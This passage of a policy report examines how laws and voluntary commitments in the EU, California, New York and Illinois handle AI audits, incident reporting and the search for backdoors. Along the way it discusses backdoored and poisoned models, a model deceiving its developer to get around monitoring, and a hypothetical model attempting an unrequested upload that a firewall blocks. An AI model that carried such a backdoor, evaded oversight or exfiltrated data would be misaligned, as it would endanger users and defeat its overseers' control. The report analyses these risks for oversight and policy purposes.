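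The cost is easier to justify for a large service than for a small one. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million a year, it adds about a fifth of a cent to each call on a service with 10 million calls a week. A small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model would have fewer calls to spread the cost over. Several such companies could split the cost of auditing the original model and pay separately for a check of their own changes.

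### Who pays the auditor and who checks it

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over the result, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Independence rules in other industries often treat a client as a concern when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. This limit would be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audited five of them and did no other work would receive an average of 20% of its fees from each.

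For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. Governments could pay, or developers could contribute to a common fund from which an independent body hires auditors. A common fund would keep the cost with the industry without letting a developer choose a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers.

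Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards with government approval, inspect completed audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Auditors would have to record their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

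The body could also test auditors by giving them a mix of clean models and models with planted backdoors. It would then publish how many backdoors each auditor found and how many false alarms it raised. The test would need many models, because even a perfect score on 20 planted backdoors would leave an auditor's true miss rate uncertain.

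## What laws and commitments require after release

Much of the monitoring and auditing described so far is voluntary. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require parts of it, and companies promised more in two agreements in autumn 2026. Most of these rules only require a company to report harm that has already happened. The EU's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems is the closest to a duty to look for backdoors, but it does not apply until December 2027.

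| Rule | Who has the duty | Main duties after release | From | Maximum penalty | Must anyone look for backdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, and partly the deployer | Monitor the system in use, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover where the EU's AI Office supervises, otherwise national penalties | Partly, through measures against poisoning "where appropriate" |
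| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Test the model, and track and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Not by name, though the code of practice includes checks for tampered training data |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
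| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Report the same incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Report the same incidents within 72 hours, and (large developers only) undergo a yearly audit | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | December 31, 2026 | None | Depends on standards due by January 31, 2027 |
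| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Allow some outside testing and share alerts | November 9, 2026 | None | Not specifically |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, or into use, under its own name. *Post-Market Monitoring and Incident Reporting*, an unofficial guide to the Act, explains that Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in real use, to check that they still meet the Act's requirements.

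One of those requirements, in Article 15, is cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. Together, the two articles could oblige a company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model to check that model for backdoors. But "where appropriate" is vague, and no regulator has had to decide whether the duty includes scanning the weights, because the duties have not begun.

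The European Union's requirements for AI in listed uses such as hiring were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that the duty to report serious incidents moves to the same dates. The August 2026 date in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is therefore out of date.

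A system already in use by those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider could argue that routine fine-tuning is not a significant change, even though fine-tuning can introduce a backdoor.

Article 73 covers incident reports. A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

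- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, depending on its severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has not caused such an incident, so a provider who found one would not have to report it under Article 73.

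Two other articles suit a suspected backdoor much better than Article 73 does, because they can apply before any harm occurs. Under Article 20, a provider who learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate the cause immediately and inform the authorities. Under Article 26, a deployer who suspects such a risk must tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system.

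Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Anthropic found the January incident in its own records about seven months later, by which time logs kept for only six months would have been gone.

The 2026 regulation also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. When the same company or group of companies makes both a system and its underlying model, the AI Office can now enter business premises, copy records, order access to the system and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to preserve data, which an investigator would want as soon as an alarm is raised. National authorities still supervise most other deployers.

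### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them adversarially, track serious incidents and report those incidents to the AI Office. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

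The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories promise to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. They also promise to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators free access.

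The code's measures against insiders include a duty for companies that sign it to check training data for signs of tampering. This duty doesn't extend to the finished model, so the check would miss a backdoor that someone wrote directly into the weights. It would probably also miss Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which contained no German.

### Three state laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the model for the other two state laws. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted nearly the same definitions when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business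 law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, also uses nearly the same definitions.

All three laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
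3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth form can apply before anyone is hurt. It might cover a model that learned to behave well in training and pursue another aim after release. It probably would not cover a poisoned model that writes weaker code, because the model can do that without deceiving its developer. If an intruder altered a few neurons to plant a backdoor, the developer would not have to report it under the first form until someone died or was injured.

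The fourth form also excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible because developers might run fewer stress tests if they had to report every deception the tests elicited. However, a search for hidden triggers is arguably also an evaluation designed to elicit deception, so a developer who found a backdoor that way might not have to report it to the state, even if people were already using the model.

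The three states' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions of an incident. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which may be well before an investigation ends. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and let developers amend their reports later.

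Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A customer could therefore keep using an affected model without learning of the report.

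### When a company's own promises become binding

California also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights and respond to incidents. New York will require this from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2028. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined.

The state laws are most likely to lead to a search for backdoors if a developer commits to one in writing. A promise to scan every new version for triggers, for example, would become a legal duty. But the laws don't require developers to make such a promise, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to promise less.

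The framework must cover how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from unauthorised changes. None of the three laws defines "unreleased". It could include the weights of a closed model that millions of people use through a service, or only those of a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The first reading would be far more useful against tampering after release.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

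The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency reports, and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for that task. A company that never promised to search for triggers could therefore pass the audit with a backdoor in its model, and its auditor would have no clear right to run a scan. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

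### Commitments without penalties

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

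The accord could bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois does. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are to hire their auditors. Those standards could still include a search of every new version for triggers. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that ignored them would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

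France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines. Shared alerts could help with a backdoor that has victims in several countries, if the signatories count failed attempts as serious.

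### A blocked upload under each rule

Suppose a company with offices in New York and Paris downloads an open-weight model from a foreign developer. It builds a tool on the model to screen job applications and runs the tool on its own servers. In January 2027, the model tries to upload a file to an unknown address without being asked, and the firewall blocks the attempt. This resembles the Qwen case, except that the company is using the model for real work.

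Under New York law, the company has no duty to report because it did not train the model. The foreign developer would have to report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any frontier developer whose model is accessible in those states, wherever the developer is based.

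However, the model may fall below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 30 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is around 5% of the threshold.

Even if the model were large enough, the upload would not meet the definition. Nobody was hurt, and no catastrophic risk materialized. The model may have tried to get past the company's controls, but the fourth type of incident involves deceiving the developer. The answer would be the same in California and Illinois.

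An earlier version of the RAISE Act came closer to covering the upload. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives as one example of a safety incident a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An unrequested upload fits that description, but the event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. The National Law Review lists another example from the earlier wording, a critical failure of technical controls, but here the firewall worked. Even if the upload had qualified, the developer would have been the one required to report it, and might never have heard about it.

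The European Union's rules for high-risk systems will not yet apply in January 2027. If the company first put the tool into use in 2028, it would be both the provider and the deployer, because it built the tool for its own use. The blocked upload would not be a serious incident, because it led to no harm. But if the file contained applicants' personal details, the company would have good reason to think the tool endangered their right to data protection. It would then have to investigate, inform the national authority and stop using the tool.

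The foreign developer would have to report serious incidents to the AI Office if its model posed a systemic risk. But the model was trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the blocked upload caused no harm to report. The AI Act would not apply to a tool that a laboratory had built purely for research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

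The voluntary White House accord binds neither company, because it covers only the six that signed it. The Paris Call, also voluntary, would matter only if one of the two had signed it.

In January 2027, none of these rules would require anyone to report the upload. The company could still tell the developer, publish its records as Cohere did, or use the channel that each state must provide for the public. The state offices must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. If the upload had succeeded, other laws would apply. For example, EU data protection law normally requires a company to report a leak of personal data within 72 hours.

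### The dispute over stronger duties

Supporters of the state laws argue that companies should not be left to judge their own safety. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, spoke of a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's law in the state senate, asked whether anyone would let carmakers sell a car with no brakes. His comparison would justify a stronger law than New York's RAISE Act. A regulator can test a car's brakes, while the act mainly requires AI developers to publish their own safety plans and report the worst accidents.

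California and New York both considered stronger versions of their AI safety laws. A draft of California's SB 53 included yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no such audits, and a later California Legislature analysis records a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York lawmakers removed a requirement for outside auditors from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul then proposed further cuts after lobbying by the technology industry. The resulting amendments reduced the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE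 Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Some of this restraint had practical reasons. The California committee chose 2030 because there were too few AI auditors to meet the demand. Separate state rules also make compliance harder. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls New York's law "another unique state standard". Meta made a similar complaint about the EU's code and refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

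Another criticism is that these laws regulate the wrong models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That concern is reasonable for backdoors, since Souly and colleagues planted them in models with as few as 600 million weights. The model in the hypothetical was also far below the state threshold. But extending every duty to small developers would burden many companies that could not afford an audit.

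If a wider definition of an incident required companies to report every action that no user had requested, a single busy service could send regulators thousands of false alarms a week. A more practical rule would require companies to report an attempted upload or break-in, even a blocked one, only if it happened again when staff reran the task. That rule would still miss a rare event like the one Cohere saw, so companies might also need to report serious attempts that don't recur.

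The dispute reached Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the leaked bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would rarely meet that standard, because nobody could show when the attacker would use it.

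The bill would also override some state laws. If those included SB 315, the country would lose its only mandatory yearly audit of frontier developers, unless the federal law contained an equivalent. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. These inside evaluators could search a model for triggers, which the state laws do not provide for. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals.

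The criticism is plausible for any rule that applies to every developer, since an audit with access to a model's internals may cost $1 million. It is weaker against a rule like Illinois's, which exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above that threshold about 0.2% of its revenue.
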